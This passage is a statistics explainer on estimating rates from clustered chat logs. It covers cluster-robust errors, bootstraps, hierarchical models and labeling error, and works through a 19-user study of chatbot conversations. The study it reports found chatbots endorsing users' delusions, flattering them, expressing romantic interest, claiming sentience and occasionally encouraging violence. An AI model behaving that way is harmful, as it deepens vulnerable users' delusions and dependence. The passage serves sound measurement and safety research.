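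The t interval is exact only if users' rates follow a bell curve. This hardly matters with many users, but it can matter a lot with few. Suppose one user in ten has a high rate of some behavior and everyone else has almost none. A random sample of 19 users has a 13.5% chance of including no high-rate user. When that happens, the interval lies just above zero, well below the true average. In the earlier population of users with rates of 80% or 10%, two users of the same kind would have nearly equal rates, so even a critical value of 12.7 wouldn't make the interval wide enough to reach the true average of 45%.

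### The cluster-robust standard error

A t interval on users' rates doesn't apply to the pooled rate, or to a regression in which every message has equal weight. For these, researchers can keep all the messages and calculate a cluster-robust standard error. Statisticians and economists developed it in the 1980s, and Miller brought it into model evaluation in 2024. If sᵢ is the score of observation i and s̄ is the mean of all n scores, then

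clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every i and j that are different observations from the same cluster. The sum is positive when messages from the same user tend to agree. For yes/no labels, the formula is practically the same as

clustered SE = √( (y₁ − n₁p̂)² + … + (y_G − n_Gp̂)² ) / n,

where yᵢ is user i's number of positive messages, nᵢ is the user's total and p̂ is the pooled rate. The count method for estimating ρ uses the same squared terms.

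Miller's clusters were groups of related test questions. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one for a reading test with many questions about each passage, 1.88 times as large for math problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 times as large for another reading test. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

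*GYROval* later drew on Miller's paper but also warns, in its discussion of methods, that cluster-robust standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. Miller multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is reasonable for tests with hundreds of passages or problems but not for 19 people.

The standard error is too small because the formula measures each user's distance from a pooled rate that includes that user's own data. For the five users above, with equally long logs, the formula gives 7.1 points instead of 7.9. Most software corrects this by multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), which is exact for a rate when all logs have the same length.

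The correction isn't enough when the logs differ in length. User 1 supplied 31% of the messages in the 19-user study, so if that user's rate is unusual, it pulls the pooled rate 31% of the way toward it. The formula uses only the remaining distance between the two rates, so it understates the deviation of the user with the most influence on the pooled rate. Assuming that all logs are long, that users' rates are equally variable and that log length is unrelated to the rate, the estimated variance is on average only about 71% of the true variance even after the correction, which makes the standard error about 15% too small.

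### How often the intervals fail

The economists Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007) measured the consequences by simulation in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Evan Miller who wrote about model evaluation.) They generated data with between 5 and 30 groups of 30 observations each, then tested a true hypothesis about a regression coefficient at the 5% level. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of groups. The table gives the false alarm rates, which should be about 5%. A 95% interval would miss the true value at the same rate. The parts below explain the corrections in the last four rows.

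| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations treated as independent | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Leave-one-out error | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap of the estimate | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

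The second, third and fourth rows use the critical value of 1.96. With ten groups, replacing it with 2.31, the value from a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, lowered the cluster-robust error's false alarm rate to about 8%. Unequal group sizes raised the false alarm rate. With 1.96, it was 18.3% when five of the ten groups had 10 observations and the other five had 50.

This imbalance is mild compared with that in the 19 chat logs, where the longest is almost a thousand times the length of the shortest. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simulation in which one cluster holds half of all observations. The false alarm rate rose with the number of small clusters, approaching 50% with 201 clusters. A real study of corporate law that clusters companies by state would have a similar imbalance, because roughly half of all US incorporations are in Delaware.

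*GYROval* repeats a common rule that about 50 clusters are enough. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed number because they consider 20 clusters fairly reliable in favorable cases, while even 200 may not be in unfavorable ones. Very small clusters usually neither hurt nor help. The five shortest logs in the 19-user study hardly affect the pooled rate, so the study is closer to one with 14 very unequal users.

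Researchers also have to choose the right clusters. Cameron and colleagues simulated a policy with no effect, using real wage data from six US states. Clustering by state and year, as if a state's different years were unrelated, gave false alarms 44% of the time. Clustering by state lowered this to 15%. Clustering chat messages by conversation is the same mistake as clustering by state and year, because one person's conversations also resemble each other.

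### Correcting the standard error

Bias-reduced standard errors enlarge each user's squared term to correct for that user's influence on the estimate. When the estimate is a pooled rate and user i supplied a share wᵢ of the messages, the version called CV2 divides the user's term by 1 − wᵢ, and CV3 divides it by (1 − wᵢ)². User 1's term is multiplied by 1.45 with CV2 and by 2.10 with CV3.

To calculate the CV3 standard error, researchers delete one user, recalculate the pooled rate, put the user back and repeat this for everyone else. They then add up the squared changes, multiply by (G − 1)/G and take the square root. This is the leave-one-out error in the table of simulations. Under the assumptions used above for the 19 logs, the standard error would be about 7% too small with CV2 and 4% too large with CV3. MacKinnon and colleagues generally prefer CV3, although it can occasionally be too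 cautious.

The critical value also needs correcting. Kish's effective number of users treats the 19 unequal logs as 6.5 equal ones, which would suggest a critical value of about 2.5. A Satterthwaite approximation is more precise. It calculates how much the variance estimate would fluctuate from study to study, then uses the t distribution whose degrees of freedom match that fluctuation. With equal logs, the degrees of freedom are again G − 1.

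For the pooled rate in the 19-user study, it gives just over two degrees of freedom with CV2, under the same assumptions, so the critical value is about 3.9. There are so few degrees of freedom because user 1's squared term makes up, on average, more than half of the variance estimate. Kish's number measures the precision of the pooled rate, but not how well researchers can estimate that precision.

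The user-average rate keeps all 18 degrees of freedom, so its critical value is 2.10. For a behavior with a rate of 50% and a ρ of 0.1, the margin would be about 8 points for the user-average rate and about 22 points for the pooled rate. For chatbots' romantic messages, the standard deviation of users' rates is at least 8.9 points by the earlier calculation, so the t interval around the user average of 9.1% must extend at least 4 points to either side. The formula for independent messages would put a margin of 0.2 points around the pooled rate of 21.5%.

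A Satterthwaite approximation requires a model of how messages within a cluster are correlated, and it gives a different adjusted critical value for each quantity in a regression. MacKinnon and colleagues know of no evidence that these values outperform CV3 or the wild cluster bootstrap across a range of cases, and they recommend them mainly as a check.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by generating many artificial datasets from the real one. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every user and every log length, and changes only the direction in which each user departs from a hypothesized rate. To test whether the true rate could be 10%, for example, researchers would proceed as follows:

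1. Calculate the t-statistic, which is the distance between the estimated rate and 10%, divided by the cluster-robust standard error.
2. Calculate how far each user's number of positive messages is from what a rate of 10% predicts.
3. Flip a coin for each user. On heads, keep the difference, and on tails, reverse its sign, so that a user who was 500 messages above the prediction is now 500 below it.
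4. Recalculate the t-statistic from the altered differences.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

The 95% confidence interval contains every hypothesized rate with a p-value above 5%. The artificial datasets have the same unequal log lengths as the real one, so their t-statistics are distorted in much the same way and can still be fairly compared with the real one. In the simulation by Cameron and colleagues with unequal groups, this method had a false alarm rate of 6.1%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary cluster-robust error. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the method almost always, with at least 9,999 repetitions.

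But five users are too few for coin flips, because they allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. In the example with rates from 12% to 58%, all five users are above a hypothesized rate of 10%, so no combination gives a more extreme result than the real data. The real combination and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. The p-value is the same for a hypothesized rate of 1%. Since 6.25% is the minimum with five users, the test can't reject any rate at the 5% level. With six users the minimum is 3.1%, and with 19 there are 524,288 combinations. The economist Matthew Webb proposed choosing from six multipliers instead of two, which gives 7,776 combinations for five users.

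Reversing the signs also treats departures above and below the hypothesized rate as equally likely, which is doubtful for behaviors that a few users see constantly and most never see. The method also becomes less accurate as clusters grow more unequal, though MacKinnon and colleagues report that newer versions based on CV3 are more accurate in such cases.

Both the ordinary cluster-robust error and the wild cluster bootstrap can fail when only one or two clusters received the treatment under study. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o in the 19-user study is close to this case, because only user 6 talked mostly to GPT-5. With a single treated cluster, the cluster-robust error can be too small by a factor of five or more, because the estimated effect fits that cluster's average exactly and leaves no error to measure. The wild cluster bootstrap errs in the opposite direction and may almost never detect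 a real difference.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole users. Researchers draw 19 users at random from the original 19, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They keep all messages from each draw and calculate the rate. After repeating this thousands of times, they report the range of the middle 95% of results or use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

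This method works for almost any statistic and is easy to program. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, used it to study how coding agents read and write documentation. They resampled whole sessions from *SWE-chat* and, for a second dataset of code changes proposed by agents, whole repositories. Their intervals were all wider than those that assumed independence, by up to 14 times in the second dataset. The *SWE-chat* intervals may still be too narrow, because resampling by session treats a developer's separate sessions as independent.

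With few users, the middle 95% is too narrow. For the five users in the example, it extends only about 14 points to either side, compared with 22 for the t interval, because it doesn't allow for a poorly estimated standard deviation. It also can't extend beyond the lowest and highest rates in the sample. With users A and B, the only possible results are 10%, 45% and 80%.

A dominant user can also make the bootstrap unreliable. User 1 is missing from 36% of the resamples, appears once in 38% and appears at least twice in 26%. User 1 therefore contributes none of the messages in some resamples, typically about 31% when drawn once and nearly half when drawn twice. If user 1's rate differs much from the others, the resampled estimates cluster around different values. MacKinnon and colleagues consider a bootstrap distribution with more than one peak probably unreliable.

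Cameron and colleagues got better results by resampling the t-statistic instead of the estimate. For each resample, they divided the difference between its estimate and the original one by the resample's own standard error. This lowered the false alarm rate with five groups from 15.2% to 8.1%, but the rate was still 12% with unequal groups. For a pooled rate from 19 very unequal logs, none of these methods is reliable on its own. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest trying several and treating large disagreements between them as a warning.

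### When none of the users, or all of them, show a behavior

All of these methods fail if a behavior never appears. Every user's rate is then zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Researchers can instead count users and calculate an exact bound on user prevalence.

If a share q of all users would show the behavior in their logs, the chance that none of 19 randomly chosen users does is (1 − q)¹⁹. The upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

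q = 1 − 0.05^(1/19) = 14.6%.

If none of 19 users is affected, the behavior could still occur in the logs of up to about one user in seven. This is a one-sided 95% bound because the whole 5% risk of error is in one direction. Dividing 3 by the number of users gives a quick approximation, which is 15.8% here.

If all 19 users show the behavior, the same reasoning gives a lower bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error in each direction, so its lower end is the share q for which q¹⁹ = 0.025, or 82%. For counts between 0 and 19, the exact interval comes from the binomial distribution. Moore and colleagues give two counts of users who expressed romantic interest, 19 and 15. The interval is 82% to 100% for 19 users and 54% to 94% for 15.

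These bounds apply only to people who would enter a study the same way the 19 did, and to logs of similar length.

Finding no cases of a behavior can look far more reassuring when the margin of error is based on the number of messages rather than users. If a behavior appeared in none of 391,562 messages, and those messages were independent, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.0008%, or one in 130,000. But suppose 10% of users experience the behavior in a tenth of their messages, and the rest never do. The average rate across users would be 1%, about 1,300 times that bound. A random sample of 19 users would include none of the affected users 13.5% of the time, however many messages each person supplied.

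*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the same problem for safety tests in which a model produces no harmful answers. If a model answers 1% of prompts harmfully, a test needs at least 299 prompts to keep the risk of seeing no harm, and wrongly certifying the model, below 5%. Kaur's results require the trials to be approximately independent.

In a study of chat logs, each user is one independent trial, so ruling out a behavior that affects 1% of users would take 299 randomly chosen users with logs that don't show it. Ruling out a behavior that affects 0.15% of users, the share OpenAI reported as showing signs of suicidal planning in a given week, would take about 2,000.

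## What does a model with a separate rate for each user add?

A hierarchical model estimates how much the rate of misbehavior varies between users, which matters for predicting what could happen to the next user. The methods so far only put a margin around the average rate. The hierarchical model gives each user a separate rate, treats these rates as draws from a distribution, and estimates the center and width of that distribution from all users together.

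Researchers already use such models when data are grouped by person. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, uses hierarchical regressions because each participant tried each system several times and would otherwise have been counted as several people.

### From users to messages

A bell curve has no upper or lower limit, but a rate must lie between 0% and 100%. The usual solution is to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 4.7% has log-odds of −3, and a rate of 95.3% has log-odds of 3. The simplest hierarchical model for yes/no labels then has three steps:

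1. User i gets log-odds αᵢ from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. The log-odds determine the user's rate, pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−αᵢ)).
3. Each of the user's nᵢ messages shows the behavior with probability pᵢ, independently of the others.

Researchers see only the labels, so they estimate μ and σ by finding the values that make the observed counts most likely, averaging over all the rates each user could have.

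The beta-binomial model replaces the first two steps. It draws each user's rate directly from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* describes this distribution by its mean p and the intraclass correlation ρ:

pᵢ ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

This is the same ρ as in the design effect, so a researcher can use one estimate for both. The normal version is easier to extend with predictors such as conversation length. The beta-binomial version is easier to calculate with and allows a U-shaped distribution, in which most users have rates near 0% or 100%.

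### Partial pooling

If σ were zero, all users would have the same rate, and the best estimate for each would be the pooled rate. If σ were enormous, one user's log would reveal nothing about another's, and the best estimate would be that user's own percentage. A hierarchical model usually ends up between these extremes, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the beta-binomial version, the estimate for user i is

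wᵢ × (yᵢ/nᵢ) + (1 − wᵢ) × p, where wᵢ = nᵢ/(nᵢ + s).

The shrinkage weight wᵢ determines how far the estimate moves from the user's own percentage toward the average rate. Shrinking the estimate this way is equivalent to adding s imaginary messages with the average rate to every log. At ρ = 0.1, s is 9, and at ρ = 0.01, s is 99.

Suppose a behavior's average rate is 20%, but it appears in 40% of the messages from user 19, who supplied 125 messages, and in 40% of those from user 1, who supplied 121,415.

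| ρ | Weight on user 19's own data | Estimate for user 19 | Weight on user 1's own data | Estimate for user 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 38.7% | 99.99% | 40.0% |
| 0.01 | 55.8% | 31.2% | 99.9% | 40.0% |
| 0.001 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 99.2% | 39.8% |

The estimate for user 1 hardly changes, but user 19's depends heavily on ρ. When users differ little, a high percentage in a short log is probably chance, and the model moves it most of the way to the average. For common behaviors that vary a lot between users, partial pooling adds little when logs are this long. It is more useful for rare behaviors, where a short log with no cases would otherwise give an estimate of exactly zero.

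### A model of how delusions build up

Mehta and colleagues fitted a more elaborate hierarchical model to the 19 logs. In their version, each delusional message raises the log-odds that later messages will endorse a delusion, and the increase then fades. For a user's message, the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂.

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages and z₂ that of the user's own. The β's convert this influence into log-odds. Both z's start at zero in every conversation and change with each of the user's turns:

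new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u).

For the chatbot's influence, u is the number of delusional messages the chatbot has sent since the user's previous message. For the user's own influence, u is 1 if the user's previous message was delusional and 0 otherwise. Influence decays at rate λ, with a half-life of ln(2)/λ turns. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

Each user has a separate baseline and separate β's, all drawn from normal distributions, while the λ's are the same for everyone. The researchers estimated the model's 16 parameters by maximum likelihood, using a numerical method that averages over each user's possible baselines and effects. The table gives the results on the log-odds scale.

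| | Mean across users | Standard deviation between users (95% interval) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's baseline | −2.98 | 1.00 (0.72 to 1.38) | |
| Chatbot's baseline | −2.57 | 0.82 (0.58 to 1.15) | |
| Chatbot's effect on user | 1.25 | 0.62 (0.42 to 0.91) | 0.81 |
| User's effect on chatbot | 5.68 | 2.39 (1.64 to 3.49) | 0.46 |
| User's effect on self | 1.01 | 0.45 (0.30 to 0.67) | 2.40 |
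| Chatbot's effect on self | 1.25 | 0.40 (0.28 to 0.57) | 2.52 |

At the start of a conversation, a typical user has a 4.8% chance of endorsing a delusion. If the chatbot then endorses one, z₁ becomes e^(−0.86) = 0.42 by the user's next message. This raises the log-odds by 1.25 × 0.42 = 0.53 and the chance to 7.9%. If both sides endorsed delusions in every message, the influence would accumulate until the user's chance reached about 72%, mostly because of the user's own earlier messages.

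The means, 5.68 for the user's influence on the chatbot and 1.25 for the reverse, exaggerate the difference between the two. Influence fades once before the first reply, and the user's fades faster. In that first reply, a delusional user message raises the chatbot's log-odds by about 1.25, while a delusional chatbot message raises the user's by 0.53, so the ratio is 2.4 instead of 4.5.

### The typical user, the average user and the next user

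The user's baseline, with μ = −2.98 and σ = 1.00, gives three results that readers can easily confuse.

| Result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of a typical user | Convert μ to a rate | 4.8% |
| Average rate over users | Convert every user's log-odds to a rate, then average | 7.1% |
| Range for a new user | Convert μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ to rates | 0.7% to 27% |

The typical user's rate is 4.8%, meaning half of all users have a higher rate and half have a lower one. The average is higher because rates can't fall far below 4.8% but can rise far above it. A user two standard deviations below the middle has a rate about 4 percentage points lower, while a user two standard deviations above has a rate about 22 points higher. Reporting 4.8% as the average would therefore understate it by a third.

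These baselines apply when no influence has accumulated. They are well below the 15.3% of user messages that endorse a delusion across the logs, because many of those messages came after other delusional messages.

The 95% interval for μ runs from −3.44 to −2.53, or from 3.1% to 7.4% as a rate. It measures uncertainty about the typical user's rate and would narrow if more people joined the study, but it is much too narrow to cover most users' rates. The range from 0.7% to 27% describes differences between users and would stay about as wide with a million users.

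The interval for μ also shows that the effective sample size is the number of users, not the number of messages. It extends 0.455 to either side, close to the 1.96 × 1.00/√19 = 0.450 expected from 19 users. If anything, the interval is slightly too narrow, because it uses 1.96 instead of the t distribution's 2.10 for 19 users, and maximum likelihood tends to underestimate σ in small samples. Correcting both would widen it by about 10%. With the same corrections, and after accounting for the uncertainty in μ, the range for a new user becomes roughly 0.6% to 32%.

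The model also implies an intraclass correlation. On the log-odds scale, the usual formula compares σ² with π²/3, or 3.29, which is the variance of the random variation between messages in a model of this kind:

ICC = σ²/(σ² + 3.29) = 1/4.29 = 0.23.

The interval for σ corresponds to latent-scale ICCs from 0.14 to 0.37. The design effect formula needs the correlation between the yes/no labels, not the latent-scale ICC. Users' baseline rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points around their average of 7.1%, which makes this correlation only about 0.07. Using 0.23 instead would make the effective sample size about a third of what it should be.

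### Does the chatbot influence users, and does it influence all of them?

To test whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the chatbot's effect on users. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice this difference, or 2,988. The full model has three extra parameters (the effect's mean, its standard deviation and its decay rate), so the researchers compared the statistic with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. It is far above 7.8, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

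The test statistic would have been significant even if it were a hundred times smaller, so there is little doubt that the chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones in these logs. But the statistic's size depends on the number of messages, and users 1 and 2 supplied almost half of them. The statistic is also correct only if the model accounts for every other reason why neighboring messages resemble each other.

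The model gives each user one baseline for all conversations, although some conversations are about a delusion and others are about recipes or work. Both sides might endorse delusions in 60% of their messages in half of a user's conversations and never in the other half, without influencing each other. A delusional chatbot message would still be a good predictor of a delusional user message, because both occur only in the first half. The model could mistake part of this difference between conversations for influence.

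The mean effect is 1.25, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.61. This is better evidence about people than the test, because the interval's width depends on the number of users. The standard deviation of 0.62 indicates how widely the effect might hold among other users. The mean is 2.02 standard deviations above zero, so if the effect is normally distributed across users, it would be positive for about 98% of people who would enter a study in the same way.

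That 98% depends on the bell curve and on the estimate of σ. If σ were at the upper end of its interval, 0.91, the share would be 92%, and if the mean were also at its lower end, the share would be 83%. The researchers couldn't check the 98% by counting negative effects, because they would expect fewer than one among 19 users. Even if all 19 effects were positive, the exact method for counts would give a lower limit of only 82%.

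Mehta and colleagues were surprised that the chatbot's effect on the user varied less between people (0.62) than the user's effect on the chatbot (2.39). They urge caution because "between-person variance was estimated from only N=19 participants". The units also make these two figures hard to compare. Relative to their means, the effects vary by similar amounts, 50% for the chatbot's and 42% for the user's.

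They also calculated how much influence had accumulated at each message. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages added 1.09 to its own log-odds and 0.38 to the user's. These averages weight every message equally, although the intervals come from resampling whole users.

### Choosing a prior for σ

Mehta and colleagues used maximum likelihood, but many researchers fit hierarchical models with Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. When a user has sent thousands of messages, the prior for that user's rate hardly matters. The prior for σ can matter a lot, because how precisely σ can be estimated depends on the number of users, not the number of messages.

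*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) demonstrates this with coaching programs for a college admission test in eight schools. Here σ measures how much the programs' effects differed between schools. A uniform prior, which treats all values of σ as equally plausible, led to a posterior mostly below 20 points. Many researchers at the time preferred an inverse-gamma prior, which they considered neutral, but one version of it concentrated σ between about 0.5 and 5 points, and the posterior closely followed the prior. With only three of the schools, the uniform prior failed too, because it allowed unrealistically large values. Gelman replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior, which favors moderate values but has a long tail, so the estimate of σ can still be large if the data strongly support it.

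Gelman recommended a uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. With one or two groups, the uniform prior doesn't give a usable posterior, so it would fail for users A and B. Polson and Scott (2012) argued for the half-Cauchy as the default in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*. By 2018, Gelman had come to favor a half-normal prior (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 1, as he wrote in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*.

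Data from nineteen users can outweigh a weak prior on how much users differ, but not a strong one. Suppose the users' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.00, as in the delusion model. Under a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, the most probable σ is about 0.98, and the range for a new user is 0.7% to 27%. With a scale of 0.1, the most probable σ is about 0.6, and the range narrows to 1.5% to 14%. Researchers with few users should therefore report results under several priors.

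### Assumptions about users

The shape of the distribution is hard to check with few users, and Mehta and colleagues don't report a check. In the earlier population, where each user's rate is either 80% or 10%, a normal model with the same mean and standard deviation on the log-odds scale would put the typical user's rate at 40%, which no user has, and predict a range from 2% to 96%. That range covers both groups, but it takes a chart of the individual users' rates to see that there are two.

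A model may also let users differ in their baselines but not in the effects it measures (random intercepts without random slopes). This is a form of pseudoreplication, because the interval for the effect then narrows with every additional message. In the delusion model, the standard error of the chatbot's mean effect was about 0.19. Judging by the size of the likelihood-ratio statistic, it would have been near 0.02 if the researchers had assumed the same effect for all users, as they did for the decay rates.

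The basic model also assumes that a user's rate is unrelated to how much that person writes. When it estimates the mean, it gives more weight to users whose own percentages are more precise. In the beta-binomial model, this weight is roughly proportional to nᵢ/(nᵢ + s), which is also the shrinkage weight. At ρ = 0.1, user 1 gets 1.07 times the weight of user 19, so the estimate is close to the user-average rate. At ρ = 0.001, user 1 gets about nine times the weight of user 19, and the estimate moves toward the pooled rate. If rates do vary with how much people write, the model's mean can therefore lie anywhere between the user-average rate and the pooled rate.

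The model also estimates rates poorly for short logs if light users receive romantic messages at a lower rate than heavy users, because it moves the light users' estimates up toward a mean that is too high for them. Researchers can let μ depend on the length of the log, for example by adding a multiple of ln(nᵢ), but with 19 users they would have only 19 points from which to estimate that relationship.

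### Conversations, model versions and HiBayES

A hierarchical model can have more than two levels. To allow for conversations about different subjects, researchers add a deviation for each conversation and estimate the standard deviation of these deviations across conversations. The 19-user study has 4,761 conversations, which is plenty for that estimate.

The extra level can change the estimates for individual users considerably. User 19 supplied only one conversation, which is weak evidence about a person however many messages it contains. With the correlations from an earlier example, 0.4 between messages within a conversation and 0.1 between messages in a user's different conversations, the weight on user 19's own data falls from 93% to 25%, and the estimate falls from 38.7% to 24.9%. User 1, with 984 conversations, would keep a weight of about 99.7% if those conversations were equally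 long.

Model versions need different treatment because they aren't nested within users: several users can talk to the same version. A hierarchical model can handle such crossed groups, but two versions, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are too few to estimate how much versions vary. It is better to include the version as an ordinary predictor, although this doesn't make up for having only one user who talked mostly to GPT-5.

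*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It groups results by AI model, subject area and individual test rather than by user. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because reasoning questions dominate the total as heavy users do in chat logs. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subjects' scores.

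Another example used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. The agents usually solved a task on every attempt or on none. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one, and the researchers recommend the beta-binomial for tests of agents. Romantic messages in chat logs could cluster by user in a similar way.

Luettgau and colleagues say their estimates are stable even with fewer than 20 data points per test. With few clusters, however, some of that stability comes from the prior. For differences between subjects, they used a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, the strict one in the calculation above. Using the same prior for chatbot users would assume that they hardly differ from one another.

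Their rule for comparing two models is also risky with few users. They conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies inside the other's. With five users per model, both intervals could be so wide that one contains the other even though the true rates are far apart.

For AI tests, NIST recommends similar models, called generalized linear mixed models, and found that they often give narrower intervals than simple averages. They require additional assumptions, some of which researchers can check. These models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compared two sets of questions on which AI models scored about 83% on average. Scores varied more from question to question in one set, while the AI models were less consistent on each question in the other. Applied to users instead of questions, the same method would distinguish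 behaviors that everyone sees occasionally from those that a few people see constantly.

All of these models require researchers to know which observations belong together. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* instead infers the groups from the similarity of the prompts, which reduced the average error of its estimates by 4% to 73%. This might help with collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M that don't identify users, but the inferred groups may not match the users, because one person can write very different prompts and two people can write the same one.

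### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) are an alternative that doesn't estimate a separate rate for each user. Researchers specify how the average rate depends on predictors and guess how one user's messages are correlated (the "working correlation"). The standard errors are cluster-robust, so with many users they remain valid even if the guess is wrong. With 19 users they tend to be too small, as in the simulations of cluster-robust errors.

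The working correlation also affects which rate the method estimates. If researchers assume that messages are independent, every message counts equally and the result is the pooled rate. If they assume the same correlation ρ between any two of a user's messages, each user's weight is again proportional to nᵢ/(nᵢ + s), so at ρ = 0.1 the result is close to the user-average rate. To get exactly the user-average rate, researchers can assume independence and weight each message by 1/nᵢ.

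The two methods can give different estimates of an effect from the same data without either being wrong. SAS's *The GEE Procedure (Experimental)*, a software manual, compares them on a trial of a medical treatment. The treatment multiplied the odds of a good response by 3.5 on average across patients when estimated with GEE, and multiplied an individual patient's odds by 4.4 when estimated with a mixed model.

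The difference arises because averaging rates over people flattens the relationship. If people's baselines have a standard deviation of σ on the log-odds scale, an effect of β for an individual becomes approximately β/√(1 + 0.35σ²) for the population. With σ = 1, the population effect is about 14% smaller, which is almost exactly the gap in the SAS example. A company needs the population effect to predict how much a safer model would lower the rate across all users, and the individual effect to predict how much it would change the odds for a particular person.

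GEE doesn't produce a range for new users or estimates for individuals, but it is a useful check. *Deviations from the population-averaged versus cluster-specific relationship for clustered binary data* recommends fitting both models and checking whether their estimates differ by as much as theory predicts. A large discrepancy can reveal a false assumption, for instance when differences between people distort the estimated effect of earlier behavior on later behavior, which is the kind of effect the delusion model estimates. Mehta and colleagues don't report this check, but they plan to publish every message's label without its text, which would let other researchers do it.

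## How do mistakes by the AI that labels messages change the answer?

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. In the 19-user study, a language model assigned nearly all the labels, and its mistakes don't average out as the logs get longer. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1% of messages, and the model catches every case but also wrongly flags 2% of the other messages. It will flag about 3% of messages whether the logs contain a thousand or a million. A larger sample narrows the interval around that estimate, but the estimate is still about three times the true rate.

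### Why errors gather within users

One person's writing habits can mislead an annotator again and again. The study's definition of a delusional message excludes fiction, common religious beliefs and most sexual role-play. The annotator therefore has to judge from one message and the three before it whether the person means what they wrote. Moore and colleagues revised the annotator's instructions many times to help it tell role-play from sincere statements.

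Several of the logs are hard to label for this reason. One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot and then developed romantic feelings for a character it was playing, so similar lines could be fiction early in the log and sincere later. Another wrote extensively in the voice of a prophet. A third pasted versions of the same ritual text into many conversations, so an annotator that misreads it once will probably misread it in most of them. In a log with a private mythology, the annotator took a chatbot message about resurrecting people as encouragement of self-harm. If such language makes the annotator mislabel 5% of the messages in a log of 100,000, that one user adds 5,000 false labels.

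### The check of 560 labels

For each of the 28 codes, the team drew ten messages that the annotator had flagged and ten random ones, for a total of 560. Three team members rated each message without seeing the annotator's answer, and the majority rating counted as the correct label.

The annotator agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of messages, but some of that agreement is luck. Two raters who flagged messages at random, at the same rates as the annotator and the humans, would have agreed on about 49%. Cohen's kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters achieve, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (77.9 − 48.9)/(100 − 48.9), which gives 0.566 when calculated from the unrounded percentages. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was 0.613 among the human raters.

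The results differ greatly between codes.

| Code | Flagged messages in the check | Confirmed by the human majority | Kappa, annotator and humans | Kappa among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 14 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages | 18 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| User endorses a delusion | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
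| Chatbot encourages or facilitates violence | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 13 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 6 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The romance and sentience figures are therefore fairly reliable, but the 37.5% for grand significance is not. If only 4 in 13 flagged messages are correct throughout the logs, and the annotator misses none, the rate would be about 12%. Because so few messages were checked, anything from 3% to 23% is plausible. The three human raters also hardly agreed with each other on this code, and none of its 20 messages got a yes from all three, so the problem may lie as much in the definition as in the annotator.

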